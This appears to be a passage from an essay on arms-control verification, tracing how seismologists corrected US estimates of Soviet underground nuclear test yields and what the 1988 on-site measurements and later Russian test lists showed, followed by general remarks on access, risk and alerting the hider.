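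According to van der Vink and Paine, the government chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested to make sure it didn't underestimate Soviet tests. As a result, some tests near the limit appeared to exceed it, and from 1981 to 1990 the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. In 1988 the director of the US arms control agency cited the inability to confirm Soviet compliance as a reason for calling violations likely, but a measurement is not evidence of cheating if it is equally likely with or without cheating.

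Seismologists had found several indirect ways to estimate the correction. One used surface waves, which are slow and hardly affected by the hot rock under Nevada. For 33 Soviet tests, the yields estimated from P waves with the uncorrected Nevada formula were three to four times as large as those estimated from surface waves. A correction of 0.45 brought the two estimates into fair agreement for the tests in Kazakhstan.

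Hot rock also slows P waves. For decades, Soviet scientific bulletins had published the times at which P waves from earthquakes reached a station at Semipalatinsk, near the test site. The Soviet Union had presumably not expected this data to help foreigners estimate the yields of its bombs, but Evernden had used such times to calculate a correction of 0.45, give or take 0.02.

Evernden and Marsh also argue from the pattern of testing. Without a correction, the Soviet Union appears to have conducted no tests between 10 and 14 kilotons in its first three years of underground testing, and unusually many between 80 and 112. A large correction makes the pattern resemble the American one, which included many small tests of the component that sets off a hydrogen bomb. This is weaker evidence because it assumes that Soviet designers worked much as Americans did. Similar assumptions had misled American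 experts about the titanium submarine.

Studies published in the early 1970s had shown that P waves from the two countries' test sites were not directly comparable, so the government could have avoided much of its error by using evidence it already had. Even with a correction of 0.45, the estimated yields of the five largest Soviet tests since 1978 averaged about 175 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh could not tell whether those tests had slightly exceeded the limit, whether the correction was still too small, or whether some detail of the rock was responsible. They wrote that the ideal evidence would be recordings, made at or near the Soviet test sites, of distant earthquakes or explosions.

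### The joint measurements of 1988

In 1988 the two countries let each other measure one test on site. The American method used an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread. Analysts calculated the speed of the shock from how fast the cable shortened, and used that speed to estimate the yield.

The two governments kept the results secret, but the New York Times reported that American and Soviet instruments had measured the Soviet test at 115 and 122 kilotons. Sykes discusses these figures in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (1991). By his formula, a test of that size at the site has a magnitude of about 6.1. For that magnitude, the Nevada formula gives roughly 270 kilotons with the government's 1977 correction and 130 with the larger one, so the on-site measurements strongly favoured the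 larger correction.

Seismic stations had also recorded the earlier Soviet tests, so a reliable measurement of one bomb could improve the estimates for all the others at the site. The most useful observation is therefore sometimes of something other than what the analyst most wants to know about. The result hardly surprised seismologists, though. Sykes and a colleague found that it agreed with a formula they had derived from explosions elsewhere. Officials who distrusted such indirect evidence had more to learn from it.

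Even on-site measurements could be imprecise. For a yield near 150 kilotons, misjudging the distance between the bomb and the cable by one metre changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. At the matching American test in Nevada, the cables reportedly gave 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had given 140. The cable method's claimed accuracy was about 30 per cent, so the figures don't conflict.

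By 1991 Sykes could estimate yields more precisely by combining P waves with another kind of wave recorded by stations in Norway and Germany. His highest estimates for tests at the site between 1976 and mid-1988 were 169 and 170 kilotons. He concluded that these tests were all consistent with the treaty, but he could not rule out an excess of 10 per cent or less. He also estimated the yield of a July 1973 test at 193 kilotons, well above the limit that took effect three years later.

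Russia later published its own lists of tests. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards report in *A Study of Small Magnitude Seismic Events During 1961–1989* (2001) that these lists include only two underground tests at Semipalatinsk above 150 kilotons, one in November 1972 and the one in July 1973 that Sykes had singled out. Russia had an interest in denying violations, but the total yields it reported for each year also agree well with the seismic estimates.

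The American government overestimated Soviet yields for years despite published studies of the error, which supports the view that analysts leave evidence unused. But the evidence also had limits. Sykes could not rule out the 10 per cent, and the on-site measurement reduced the uncertainty but was too imprecise to remove it.

### When the finder cannot look

Access often depends on the hider, though the finder's own government can also delay or prevent it. The 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of data on each side's test sites once both countries had ratified it. The United States did not seek ratification at the time, so the exchange did not happen until June 1988. In 1979 the Americans proposed putting a seismic station in the Soviet city of Obninsk, and Moscow agreed a few months later. By then the United States had restricted technology exports because of the Soviet intervention in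 Afghanistan, and it decided it could not supply the equipment.

Cooperation also works best for activities that the hider admits to. The cable method needs advance notice of a test and a hole beside the bomb, so it cannot detect a secret test. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has not entered into force, and *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test* notes that the treaty provides for on-site inspections only once it has.

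Observation can also be risky. In October 1962 an American colonel put the chance of losing a U-2 over Cuba at one in six, and officials feared that a lost plane would bring demands for an invasion. An AI might find a safer observation that was nearly as informative, or show that the dangerous one was worth the risk, but political leaders would still have to approve the mission.

Delay matters most when the hidden object can move. Five well-chosen yes-or-no answers would have been enough to find an MX missile among its 23 shelters, but the attacker would have had to get all five and act on them before the Air Force shuffled the missiles again.

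An observation can also alert the hider. A plane that suddenly circles one valley reveals that the finder suspects it, and the hider may cover or move the launchers. A hider with a comparable AI could even predict the most informative observation and prepare for it. The finder may then do better to choose observations partly at random, gaining less information on average but having a better chance of catching the hider unprepared.
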